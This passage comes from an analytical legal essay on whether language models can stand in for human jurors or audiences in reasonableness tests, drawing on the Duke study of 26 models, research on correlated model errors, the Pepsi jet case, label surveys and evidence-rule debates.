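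The consent experiment supports only a comparative claim. A user of the models could say that people will probably see more consent when a seller lies about a side benefit than when he lies about what the product is. The user could not conclude that people will think the customer did not consent, because the models' ratings for the lie about points fell on the wrong side of the midpoint. A court usually needs that second conclusion, since it has to decide whether a particular customer consented rather than compare two versions of the story.

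A model can get the direction of every effect right and still rank the effects wrongly. Changing the lie moved people's consent ratings by 1.04 points and their importance ratings by 0.85, but it moved the models' consent ratings by 0.35 and their importance ratings by 1.40. This is a reason for caution about another of Arbel's suggestions, that a lawyer could use simulated jurors to decide whether to emphasise industry custom or the low cost of a precaution. The models ranked those two facts correctly in the negligence study, but the lawyer would be relying on a comparison of effect sizes, which the models often get wrong.

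Human answers to one version of a case can improve the models' estimate for another, but not always enough to settle which way people lean. Suppose a court had a survey about the product lie, with an average consent rating of 3.68, and used the models only to predict how the rating would change for the points lie. Adding the models' shift of 0.35 would give an estimate of 4.03, barely above the midpoint. That is much closer to the real average of 4.72 than the models' own rating of 2.42. But the uncertainty in the shift alone, from 0.19 to 0.50, would put the estimate anywhere from 3.87 to 4.18, so the court would have to survey people about the points lie as well.

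## Twenty-five reasonable amounts: 26 models against 500 people

Arbel's experiments measure how far models' ratings move when the facts of a case change. Courts often need to decide what amount is reasonable instead, such as how many hours of notice or dollars of extra cost. Patel and colleagues at Duke University put 25 such questions to people and to language models. Thirteen came from Tobia's 2018 study, in which people usually placed the reasonable amount between the average and the ideal. The other twelve include how long the police should hold a driver at a traffic stop, how long the government can detain an immigrant before deportation, and how much a city can charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park.

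The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About half gave the reasonable amount for each question, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The researchers told both groups to imagine that they were judging in a legal setting. The survey took 6 minutes and 41 seconds on average, or at most 16 seconds per question, so the answers are quick impressions. A jury that had heard evidence might answer differently.

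The 26 models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They received the same instructions as the people who gave reasonable amounts, but were also told to reply with a number and no reasoning. Each model answered each question 20 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 520 answers per question. Patel and colleagues used no personas and supplied no facts beyond the question. They argue that ordinary users would start with simple questions like these.

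### Three ways to measure a difference

For each question, the researchers compared the models' answers with those of the people who gave reasonable amounts, using three statistical tests.

The Brown–Forsythe test compares spread by measuring how far each answer is from its group's median, then checking whether the average distance is larger for people or for models. The biggest difference was on the share of profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features, where people disagreed widely and the models hardly at all.

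The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of people's answers with that of the models' answers. Its statistic is the largest gap, at any amount, between the share of people and the share of model answers at or below that amount. For the hourly fee that a charity should pay its lawyers, this gap was 75 percentage points.

The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human answer, counting a tie as half. A result of 50 per cent means that neither group tends to give higher numbers. For immigrant detention, the result was 94 per cent, so the models tended to give higher numbers than people did.

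After a correction for running each test 25 times, people and models differed significantly in spread on 20 questions, in the whole distribution on 23 and in direction on 19. They differed on all three tests for 16 questions. Only two questions showed no significant difference on any test: how many weeks late a construction project can be, and how many inappropriate comments a co-worker can make before somebody should report them.

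Patel and colleagues still conclude that the models broadly track people. A statistically significant difference can still be small. The gap between the distributions reached 50 percentage points on only four questions. The chance that a model's answer was higher than a person's was at least 80 per cent, or at most 20 per cent, on only four questions too. Five questions met at least one of these thresholds: lawyers' fees, immigrant detention, safety spending, non-compete agreements and the error on a used car's odometer.

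The tests also count the 520 answers from 26 models as separate respondents, so the numbers of significant differences are probably somewhat too high.

That supports the researchers' favourable reading, but they go too far in saying that no model average or median was "wildly divergent" from the human one. The models' median for immigrant detention was nine times the human median.

### When a standard becomes a rule

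Nearly every model answer to the question about a landlord's notice before entering a flat for repairs was 24 hours. People's answers varied more, and the published test results allow a rough reconstruction of them if we assume that every model answer was exactly 24. The largest gap between the distributions was 44 percentage points, so 44 per cent of people would have given more than 24 hours. The chance that a model's answer was higher than a person's was 32 per cent. That figure equals the share of people who gave less than 24 hours plus half the share who gave exactly 24, so about 8 per cent gave less and 48 per cent gave exactly 24.

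The models gave the most common human answer nearly every time, but only about half of the people did. Most of the people who disagreed wanted more notice. A tenant's lawyer would want the court to know that, but the models' answers show almost no sign of it.

Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. Under a standard, a burst pipe would justify less warning than a routine repair. But their questions included no circumstances, and a model that always answers 24 hours to such a question might well answer differently if told that a pipe had burst. In Arbel's experiments, models often responded to new facts more strongly than people did. The Duke study found a uniform starting point, which matters most when a user asks a short question and accepts the first answer.

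The researchers compared agreement across questions using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between a group's answers and the group's median. A deviation of zero means at least half of the answers were identical.

| Question | People's median deviation | Models' median deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a permit to demonstrate | $75 | $0 |
| Share of profits spent on car safety | 5 points | 2 points |
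| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 8 days | 60 days |

The models usually answered $50 for the permit, but their answers about detention varied more than people's. Homogeneity, meaning answers that vary less than people's, was common but far from universal. The researchers published deviations for 22 of the 25 questions, leaving out landlord notice, non-compete agreements and medical details. The models' deviation was smaller than people's on 13 questions, equal on four and larger on five. Four of the 20 significant differences in spread come from questions on which the models had the larger deviation.

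Some of the uniformity may also come from the data cleaning, in which the researchers removed answers far outside the middle half of each group. They call this cautious because it trims the more scattered human answers, bringing them closer to the models' answers. But when most answers are close together, it also removes mild disagreement. For the question of how many days a business should have to accept a contract, trimming and the removal of unusable replies left only 392 of the 520 model answers. At least 219 of the roughly 250 human answers remained on every question.

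Statutes could explain some of the fixed numbers. California's Civil Code presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice for a landlord's entry. Federal immigration law gives the government 90 days to deport a person after a removal order becomes final, and generally requires detention during that time. The models' median for detention was also 90 days. Patel and colleagues do not draw this connection. They say that training data is unlikely to contain answers to their questions the way it contains the minimum age for a senator. But for landlord notice, at least, a model could have learned the number from a statute and from the many websites that explain it to tenants.

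Recall fits the models' answers about landlord notice better than their answers about detention. The detention answers had a median deviation of 60 days, so no more than about half of them can have been exactly 90 days. Recall fits the answers about the wait for a criminal trial even less well, since the models' median was 12 weeks and the federal Speedy Trial Act generally allows 70 days, or 10 weeks.

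If a model is recalling a statute, its answer is evidence of what a legislature decided but little evidence of what ordinary people consider reasonable. The answer would help a Californian tenant who only wanted to know the law, but not an Arizonan, because Arizona generally requires two days' notice.

### Why several models are not like several people

A judge who distrusts one model might ask several and take the average. Averaging works well with people when their errors differ, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It does little when everybody errs in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, use a standard formula to work out how many independent answers a set of *N* answers is worth:

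effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of two answers. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, in which case each answer counts in full, and 1 if they are identical, in which case any number of answers counts as only one.

Fifteen small open models estimated quantities that nobody could know exactly. The correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65.

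Larger commercial models have shown the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three rival companies. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. With 26 in each group, the figures would rise to 1.3 for the models and 4.3 for the people.

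A reasonable amount, unlike a forecast, has no right answer. But a court that uses models to estimate public opinion can treat their distance from public opinion as the error. If most models give answers about immigrant detention that are far above what people consider reasonable, a larger panel will repeat the mistake while seeming more authoritative.

Taking a vote has the same weakness. In the legal quiz reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

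Evidence from questions without a right answer is closer to the Duke study. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) had 105 models name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. When naming a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time. For 14 categories, Parikh gave each model one vote and compared the results with the first answers that American students gave in a study from around 2004. The most common answer took 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the students'. The models' answers were as varied as an even split among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for the students.

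The two groups also had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories. The comparison is rough, because the students listed as many examples as they could while each model gave one word. Still, it suggests that models can agree strongly on an answer that isn't the most common one among people. A judge who saw 20 models agree could easily mistake their agreement for public consensus.

A small legal experiment found a similar mismatch. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three models and three senior law students grade a fourth model's analyses of free-speech cases. The models' grades were consistent with one another but only weakly related to the students' grades.

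There are reasons not to exaggerate the similarity. Patel and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who argued that models form an "Artificial Hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the paper had no human answers to compare with and that its threshold for similarity was too low. Between 20 and 32 per cent of answers that expressed different ideas passed it, because any two replies to the same question have a lot in common. The answers in Jiang's paper passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Parikh's method avoids the problem by counting exact matches between single words, and the Duke study does so by comparing numbers.

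Asking different models helps a little. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured the similarity of open-ended answers and found an average of 0.857 within one model and 0.750 between models. Most pairs of models were still more alike than people were. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures of wording, structure, style and meaning, and found that models tend to say similar things in different words. Different wording would do little to help a judge decide whether ten minutes was too long.

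None of the 26 models in the Duke study dates from 2026. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (October 2026) summarizes the study and mentions plans to test more chatbots and a more diverse group of people, but gives no newer results. Related studies disagree about how models change across releases. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that models had become more repetitive but less like one another on most of the measures that changed. Parikh separated small models from large ones and found no general trend across releases.

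Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had 18 models pick the most important sentences in 120 web documents and compared the choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. Newer models agreed with each other more than older ones did. On a scale where zero means that two selections overlap only as much as the position and length of the sentences would predict, pairs of readers scored 0.040, pairs of models from 2024 scored 0.056 and pairs from 2026 scored 0.178. In a typical document, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of the 14 sentences that each picked, compared with 4.1 for two readers. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but no model clearly agreed with a reader more than another reader did.

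Newer models usually reason before they answer, but the Duke instructions prohibited this. Allowing it may not restore much variety. Parikh could switch reasoning off in 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with reasoning on.

### Answers that favour governments and companies

The majority tilt alone should narrow the models' answers around a common human view, but on several questions the models' median differed from people's. Patel and colleagues single out seven questions on which the models seemed to favour governments or companies. The last column of the table gives the result of the direction test, where 50 per cent would mean no tendency either way.

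| Question | People's median | Models' median | Chance that a model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days | 94% |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 79% |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 66% |
| GPS tracking of a suspect without a warrant | 1 | 2 | 62% |
| Share of profits spent on car safety | 15% | 5% | 17% |
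| Length of a non-compete restriction | 6 months | 12 months | 78% |
| Likelihood that a polluter pollutes again | 50% | 30% | 29% |

The GPS row has no unit because the paper gives two. The question and the tables use weeks, but the discussion of the results uses days. Weeks seems more likely, since that is what the participants read. The models' median was twice the human one in either unit, but two weeks of secret tracking is a much greater intrusion than two days.

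Detention is the clearest case. At least half of the people gave a figure between 2 and 18 days, so the models' median of 90 days can't be an exaggerated version of the usual human answer. A government lawyer who offered that median as evidence of what the public finds reasonable would badly mislead the court.

The other questions give weaker support for a general political or commercial leaning. A low answer to the pollution question is hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues take it to mean that the models think companies are less likely to pollute again. But the question asked for a "reasonable" likelihood, so an answer of 30 per cent might mean that a higher risk would be unacceptable, which is the stricter view.

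Three significant differences outside the table also point the other way. The models tended to give lower prices than people did for a permit to demonstrate, which favours protesters over the city. They also allowed a builder less in unexpected costs on a $10,000 contract and accepted fewer data breaches at a technology company. But the models tended to accept higher interest rates and shorter notice from landlords, so there may still be some tilt towards the stronger party. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the questions to detect such a tilt. They also did not ask about participants' politics, and say that their sample may have leaned liberal.

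Another explanation is that the models' answers were pulled towards what usually happens. Their median for the wait before a criminal trial was 12 weeks, between the 9.6 weeks that Tobia's participants found legally reasonable and the 17.1 they thought was average, though Tobia's figures are means, so the comparison is not exact. A low figure for safety spending could reflect what car makers spend, and 12 months could be a typical term in a non-compete agreement. Current practice often suits governments and companies because they had a large part in setting it, so a model that described it accurately could appear to favour them.

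The study can't test this explanation because, unlike Tobia's, it had no group that estimated the average amount. Patel and colleagues asked half their participants for ideal amounts to find out whether the models' answers moved towards or away from the ideal, but their three tests use only the reasonable amounts. A third group estimating averages would show whether the models' answers equated common practice with reasonable practice, the mistake Hand warned against in the tugboat case.

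### Which people the models resemble

Patel and colleagues also report that the models' answers were closer to those of men than women, of white people than others, of people aged 45 and over than younger people, and of people with a bachelor's degree than those without one.

To reach this result, the researchers rescaled the answers so that questions in dollars and questions in days counted equally. They then treated each set of 25 answers as an arrow in 25-dimensional space and compared the directions of a model's arrow and a person's using cosine similarity, a measure based on the angle between them that is 1 when they point the same way. All six model families showed the same pattern when the researchers compared them with each group's typical answers.

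For the statistical tests, the researchers built simulated respondents by drawing each answer from a group's pooled answers to that question. One simulated woman might therefore combine the answers of 25 different women. The average similarity to the models was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women. Cohen's *d*, the usual measure of effect size, was 0.10 for sex, 0.20 for age, 0.22 for ethnicity and 0.25 for education.

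Those are small effects. With a *d* of 0.10, a randomly drawn simulated man would be closer to the models than a randomly drawn simulated woman about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. For education, the figure is about 57 per cent. These effects already cover all 25 questions, so they include any compounding of small differences on single questions, which the researchers suggest can happen.

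All four differences have *p*-values below 0.001, which sounds like strong evidence. However, the *t*-statistic behind each *p*-value depends on the number of simulated respondents:

*t* = *d* × √(*n*/2)

where *n* is the number of simulated respondents in each group. The published values imply about 10,000 per group. At a *d* of 0.10, this gives a *t* of about 7, when roughly 2 is enough for significance. With 100 per group, *t* would be 0.7 and nobody would report a difference. A computer can produce as many simulated respondents as the researcher likes, but all of them come from the same 250 or so people.

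The real group sizes give a better idea of the uncertainty. About 120 men and 120 women gave reasonable amounts, and at that size a *d* of 0.10 gives a *t* of about 0.8. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ethnicity, 1.6 for age and 1.9 for education, so none of the four would reach the usual threshold for significance. This is only a rough check, because a real person's 25 answers may vary differently from a simulated person's. The differences could still be real, but a larger survey would be needed to show it.

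People's own answers also differed little between groups, with significant differences on only three of the 25 questions. People with a bachelor's degree gave higher figures for lawyers' fees than those without one, and men gave higher figures than women for interest rates and permit prices. Every family of models was closer to graduates on lawyers' fees, and four of the six were closer to men on interest rates. The models were not reliably closer to either sex on permit prices.

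On both questions where the models were closer to one group, they also tended to give higher numbers than people in general. Anything that pushed up their numbers, such as training text about expensive law firms, would therefore have brought them closer to the group with the higher answers, even if they had learned nothing about how graduates or men judge what is reasonable.

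## The Pepsi jet advertisement: judging how an audience reads a message

When a court decides what an advertisement or a label conveyed, the legal question is largely what its audience understood. A statute can't determine whether people will take a message as a joke, though it can set how much notice a landlord must give. Arbel thinks the case for using a model is strongest in descriptive tests of this kind, and he begins his article with a famous example, *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999).

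In October 1995 PepsiCo began testing a promotion in the Pacific Northwest that let customers collect points from drinks packages and exchange them for merchandise. *Contracts Class Simulation* (Mark, 2024) reprints the court's opinion, which describes the television advertisement almost shot by shot. A teenager gets ready for school while captions list his T-shirt at 75 points, his leather jacket at 1,450 and his sunglasses at 175. He then lands a Harrier fighter jet next to the school's bicycle rack and says it "sure beats the bus". A final caption lists the jet at 7,000,000 points.

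John Leonard noticed that customers could buy extra points for ten cents each if they sent in at least 15 original points. He raised about $700,000 through acquaintances. In March 1996 he mailed PepsiCo 15 points, a cheque for $700,008.50 and an order form on which he had written "1 Harrier Jet". The catalogue didn't list a jet, and a real one cost about $23 million. PepsiCo returned the cheque with coupons for free drinks, and the dispute went to court.

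Judge Kimba Wood ruled for PepsiCo without a trial, partly because no reasonable, objective person would have thought the commercial offered a jet. She wrote that the teenager in it "could barely be trusted with the keys to his parents' car", that no school would let a student land a fighter, and that the $700,000 price was too good to be true. Her other two reasons applied whether or not the commercial was a joke. An advertisement is normally an invitation to do business, not an offer that a customer can accept, and New York law requires a signed document for a sale of $500 or more. An appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2000 for substantially the same reasons, according to the text on FindLaw.

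Leonard argued that a federal judge should not decide how the commercial came across. He wanted a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation", whom he described as young and open to adventure. Wood answered that judges often decide how a reasonable person would understand words. She also refused to let him look for other viewers who had tried to collect points for a jet, because their sharing his belief in the offer would not make that belief any more or less reasonable.

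That refusal is a problem for the view that the test is purely descriptive. A handful of other hopeful customers would have revealed little about the whole audience, but Wood's reasoning did not depend on how few they were. Taken literally, it would also exclude a proper survey of viewers, and therefore a simulated one. Her view is not the general rule, since other courts accept surveys in advertising disputes.

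### A dictionary for reasonable readings

Arbel proposes that a judge in Wood's position ask simulated members of the advertisement's audience how they read it, then compare their reading with her own. She could still reject their reading, much as a judge can look up a word and decide that the parties used it differently. He suggests that this might have made Wood less confident that teenagers would see only a joke. That is a guess, because none of his three experiments tested the Pepsi commercial or any other advertisement, and simulated teenagers might have agreed with her.

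A model is only partly comparable to a dictionary, because it generates its answer after the judge asks the question, and the wording of the question can change the answer. Editors write a dictionary entry before the dispute begins, and both sides can consult the same entry.

The Pepsi case would also be a poor test of the method because it is so well known. Arbel cites a count showing that eight of 15 contracts textbooks included it, and he accepts that a model could repeat Wood's conclusion without having learned how viewers think. A fairer test would disguise the facts, for example by having a cereal company advertise a submarine.

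PepsiCo's changes to the commercial suggest how to vary those facts. The company raised the price of the jet to 700 million points, and later added the words "Just Kidding". At ten cents a point, the new price was $70 million, about three times what a Harrier cost, so the offer was no longer suspiciously cheap, although flying to school was still absurd. Researchers could give each version of the disguised advertisement to a different group of people and see whether the price or the story makes them think it is a joke. A model that had only learned Wood's ruling might call every version a joke, even if people did not.

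The researchers would also have to write their own description of the advertisement, because Judge Wood's calls the pilot a "callow youth" and says that he "chortles". A clerk who pasted her description into a chatbot would also give it her conclusion along with the facts.

### Whose reading counts

Arbel describes the commercial's audience as teenagers and cites research suggesting that adolescents respond especially strongly to the rewards and social approval that advertisements promise. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception, when a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the elderly, the Commission considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group.

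The choice of group can greatly change the estimate of how many people took the offer seriously. Suppose 40 per cent of teenagers but only 5 per cent of adults thought the jet was a real prize. If one person in ten is a teenager, 8.5 per cent of the whole population believed the offer. If teenagers made up 70 per cent of the commercial's audience, 29.5 per cent of that audience believed it. A model that estimated general opinion perfectly would still understate the audience's belief by a factor of more than three.

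A judge could use a persona prompt to ask a model how a 15-year-old would react to the advertisement. Arbel supports the idea that models can do this by citing research in which they inferred psychological traits from social media posts, and did especially well with younger users. But inferring a teenager's personality from posts is a different task from predicting how that teenager would take an advertisement. Adults also wrote much of the text about teenagers, so a simulated teenager may resemble an adult's idea of one. Measuring the difference would require answers from real teenagers.

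Even within the right audience, the majority's view may not settle the legal question. To win his contract case, Leonard presumably needed more than a minority of viewers to agree with him. Under the Commission's 1983 policy, however, an advertisement can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. If 40 per cent of teenagers had believed the jet offer was real, a model that always gave the majority's reading would have missed the people whom that policy protects.

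Debt-collection law departs further from the typical reader. Many federal courts judge a collector's letter by how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand it, while the Seventh Circuit prefers the phrase "unsophisticated consumer". Courts still assume that this consumer has some basic understanding and reads with some care, so one bizarre misreading is not enough to make a letter unlawful.

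The majority tilt is a particular problem here because the court needs to know how the most easily confused readers would understand the letter. A model told to act as the least sophisticated consumer would probably produce a caricature, and nobody could check it without first deciding which real people the phrase describes. A researcher could define the group in advance, perhaps as adults who score in the lowest quarter on a reading test, ask them what the letter means, and compare the model's answers with theirs.

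### Testing a label

A torch comes in a box with "Made in USA" on the front and small print on the back saying that the bulb and battery are imported. Whether a court takes the back into account can depend on how misleading the front is. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that shoppers need not search the small print for corrections to a misleading front label. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the same court let the back label clarify a front label that was merely ambiguous.

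A useful test would therefore show one group only the front of the box and another group the whole box. A third group would see a box without the claim, because some people will assume that a torch is American regardless of the packaging. Each person would then say where they think the parts were made, first in their own words and then by choosing from a list.

The results in the table are invented. The last column applies the formula for preference tuning at β = 0.1, assuming that raters split as these shoppers do and that the starting model gives both answers equal probability.

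| Version of the box | People who think nearly all parts are American | Increase over the box without the claim | Same belief in the tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front only | 45% | 30 points | 12% |
| Full packaging | 35% | 20 points | 0.2% |
| No claim | 15% | none | almost 0% |

The researchers should decide before the test how large an increase would count as deception. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a case about heartburn medicine, a federal appeals court accepted survey evidence that a product's name misled 15 per cent of respondents. By that standard, even the full packaging in this example is misleading. The model correctly predicts that the small print makes the mistake less common, but anyone relying on its answers would clear the seller.

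Asking the model for percentages would avoid some of this sharpening. But Claude Opus 4.6 was off by an average of 14 points on yes-or-no questions in the survey research, and an error of that size could make a 20-point increase look like 6 points or 34.

A model also processes every word in its prompt, including small print on the back of the box that a shopper may never see. It will therefore tend to overstate how well a correction printed there works. Telling the model to act like a hurried shopper might help, but the researcher would then be guessing how hurried shoppers are.

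The human check should match shop conditions as closely as possible. Participants should be people who buy torches, and those in the full-packaging group should hold the box and look at it for as long as they like. With 400 people in each group, the gap between 45 and 35 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the check could show that the small print helps but not precisely how much.

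Suppose the model's predictions were registered in advance, as in the Baltimore survey, and came within a few points of the actual results for this box and several others. A court would then have some reason to trust the model on a small variation, such as moving the correction to the front. Until then, a company or regulator could use the model to choose which of fifty wordings to test on people.

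### When the answer is out of date

"Made in USA" also shows how evidence of public understanding becomes outdated. The survey behind the Commission's 2020 review dated from 1995, but everyone could see how old it was. A model's answer has no single date, because developers train it on text from many years and rarely disclose how much comes from each.

Arbel uses the term "value drift" for changes in social norms that a model's training data do not reflect. Suppose 70 per cent of shoppers in 1995 thought the phrase meant that every part was American, and only 50 per cent think so now. If two-thirds of the training text on the subject reflects opinion in 1995 and one-third reflects opinion now, a base model would give that reading 63 per cent of the time. Sharpening equivalent to a temperature of 0.5 would raise the figure to 75 per cent, which is higher than the share of shoppers who held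 that view even in 1995.

A newer model might not fix this, since its developers may have added recent text to the training data without removing the old. The model could also be repeating the Commission's standard, under which goods with an unqualified claim must be "all or virtually all" American-made. That phrase appears often in advice to manufacturers, which their lawyers are much more likely to have read than shoppers are.

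Sometimes a court needs to know how people would have understood a message in the past. Leonard saw the commercial by early 1996, so the relevant viewers are those of the mid-1990s, who had not grown up hearing about the man who sued Pepsi for a jet. A judge could tell a model to answer as a viewer from that time. To test whether the instruction works, a researcher could take questions that pollsters asked in both 1995 and 2015 and have the model answer them as people in each year would. If the model's answers barely changed where the poll results did, putting a date in the prompt would be of little use.

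### What judges have tried

The best-known experiments by judges concern words and facts rather than audiences. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper wanted his insurer to cover a claim over an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Judge Newsom, whose interest in language models predates Arbel's article, asked chatbots whether such work was "landscaping", and they answered that it was. Newsom wrote only for himself, in a concurrence, and the court decided the case on another ground, so Arbel overstates when he writes in a footnote that *Snell* adopted an approach he had developed with the law professor David Hoffman.

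Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom wanted to know whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" him. Dictionaries define the two words separately but not the phrase. He asked three chatbots, ten times each, for the phrase's ordinary meaning. The answers varied slightly in wording but shared a common core. Newsom found the variation reassuring because people also differ slightly in how they explain a phrase.

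However, thirty answers from three models are less independent than answers from thirty people. If their errors were as closely correlated as those Fortuna and Bertalanič measured in small models, the thirty answers would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Newsom used different models and a different question, so the true figure could be higher.

Repeating a question also doesn't show how much the answer depends on its wording. Critics have focused on this weakness, and Arbel cites two of their studies. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner showed in 2024 that models' survey answers can depend on details such as which option is labeled A. Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in wording changed the results, and that the same prompt could give different results a few months later. A judge can reduce the effect of wording and option order by trying many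 wordings and reordering the options. Changes over time are harder to deal with, because a company can change or withdraw a model while a case is still on appeal.

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned the conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a parked car on a hot day. The judges disagreed about whether common knowledge was enough to prove that the dog had suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in such conditions was harmful and got the answer yes. The majority doubted that ChatGPT was a good guide to common knowledge.

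The majority had a point, even though most people probably do know that hot cars are dangerous for dogs. A model can answer correctly because it has learned from veterinary advice that few people have read. Deahl asked about the danger itself, but to learn whether it is common knowledge, he would have had to ask how many people know about it, and the model's estimate might still be wrong.

Judge John Howard wrote separately in *Ross* about how courts might use AI. He has since co-written a paper on how due process limits courts' use of such tools. He and his co-authors look for the parts of a court's work where judges could use high-performing models without violating due process. Legal Theory Blog recommends the paper in *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026).

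### Evidence rules and disclosure

A party that wants to rely on a simulation has to get it admitted as evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires experts to use reliable methods, including when they rely on AI. It is less clear what happens when a party offers a program's output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who typed in the question and printed the answer. A committee of judges and lawyers drafted a new Rule 707 to apply the same reliability requirements to that output.

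The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments. In one, the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

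The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 702 therefore remains the main safeguard, and it applies most clearly when there is an expert to question.

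The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a court should ask. Furman (2026) sets out its text and explanatory note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The court would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce the output.

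A simulation of the Pepsi audience would be hard to defend on all of these points. The party offering it would need evidence that the model can predict how teenagers read advertisements, and general success with adult opinion polls would not be enough. No one can fully explain how a large model reaches a particular answer, but Furman notes that an expert could overcome that problem by describing the training and showing a low error rate in validation studies. For a simulated audience, those studies would have to compare the model's answers with those of real people.

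The opponent would also need to know exactly what the other side did. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court heard from an expert who had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge tried a similar calculation in Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

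Disclosure for a simulated audience should cover the model's exact version, the settings, the full prompt with any personas, and every answer, including those the researcher discarded. It should also cover the wordings the party tried and abandoned. Suppose only one wording in ten produces a result that favours the client. A lawyer who tries 20 independent wordings has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one favourable wording, and an opponent who sees only that prompt and its answers could not know about the others.

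None of this would cover the use that Arbel has in mind for Judge Wood. Rule 707 would apply to evidence that a party offers, not to a question that a judge asks a model in chambers. A judge could try to treat the model's answer as a fact that needs no proof, but Rule 201 generally limits that to facts beyond reasonable dispute, and an estimate of how teenagers read a joke is open to dispute. The same rule gives the parties a right to be heard if they ask. Judges should therefore make the disclosure that Arbel expects before they rule, so that a party has time to run the question again with different wording or put it to actual teenagers.

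## The Scott v. Harris chase video: whether reasonable people could disagree

Judge Wood ended Leonard's case against PepsiCo without a trial because she thought no reasonable person could have taken the offer of a jet seriously. Judges make a similar decision whenever they grant summary judgment. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby, Inc.* (1986), a factual dispute must go to trial if a reasonable jury could return a verdict for the party opposing the motion. The judge is not supposed to weigh the evidence. Even a judge who feels sure that most jurors would favour the defendant must let the case go ahead if a reasonable jury could decide the other way.

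The test therefore depends on the range of reasonable views, and a model that tilts toward the majority tends to lose that range. Researchers can measure the problem using Scott v. Harris, because the evidence was a short video that a large, varied group of Americans has watched.

### The chase

Late one evening in March 2001, a Georgia deputy clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. Harris refused to stop, and police chased him for six minutes and nearly ten miles, mostly on a two-lane road and at times above 85 miles per hour. During the chase, Harris turned into the car park of a closed shopping centre and, while escaping, hit a police car driven by Deputy Timothy Scott. Scott then took over as lead pursuer and rammed Harris's car from behind. It ran down an embankment and overturned, and the crash left Harris quadriplegic.

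Harris sued Scott for excessive force under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Two lower courts refused to end the case before trial. They accepted Harris's version of the facts, as courts normally must at that stage. In that version, he had stayed in control of his car on mostly empty roads.

In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court Justices rejected Harris's account of a police chase. Cameras in the police cars had filmed the chase, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the film discredited Harris's account so thoroughly that "no reasonable jury could have believed him". He compared the chase to a frightening one from a Hollywood film.

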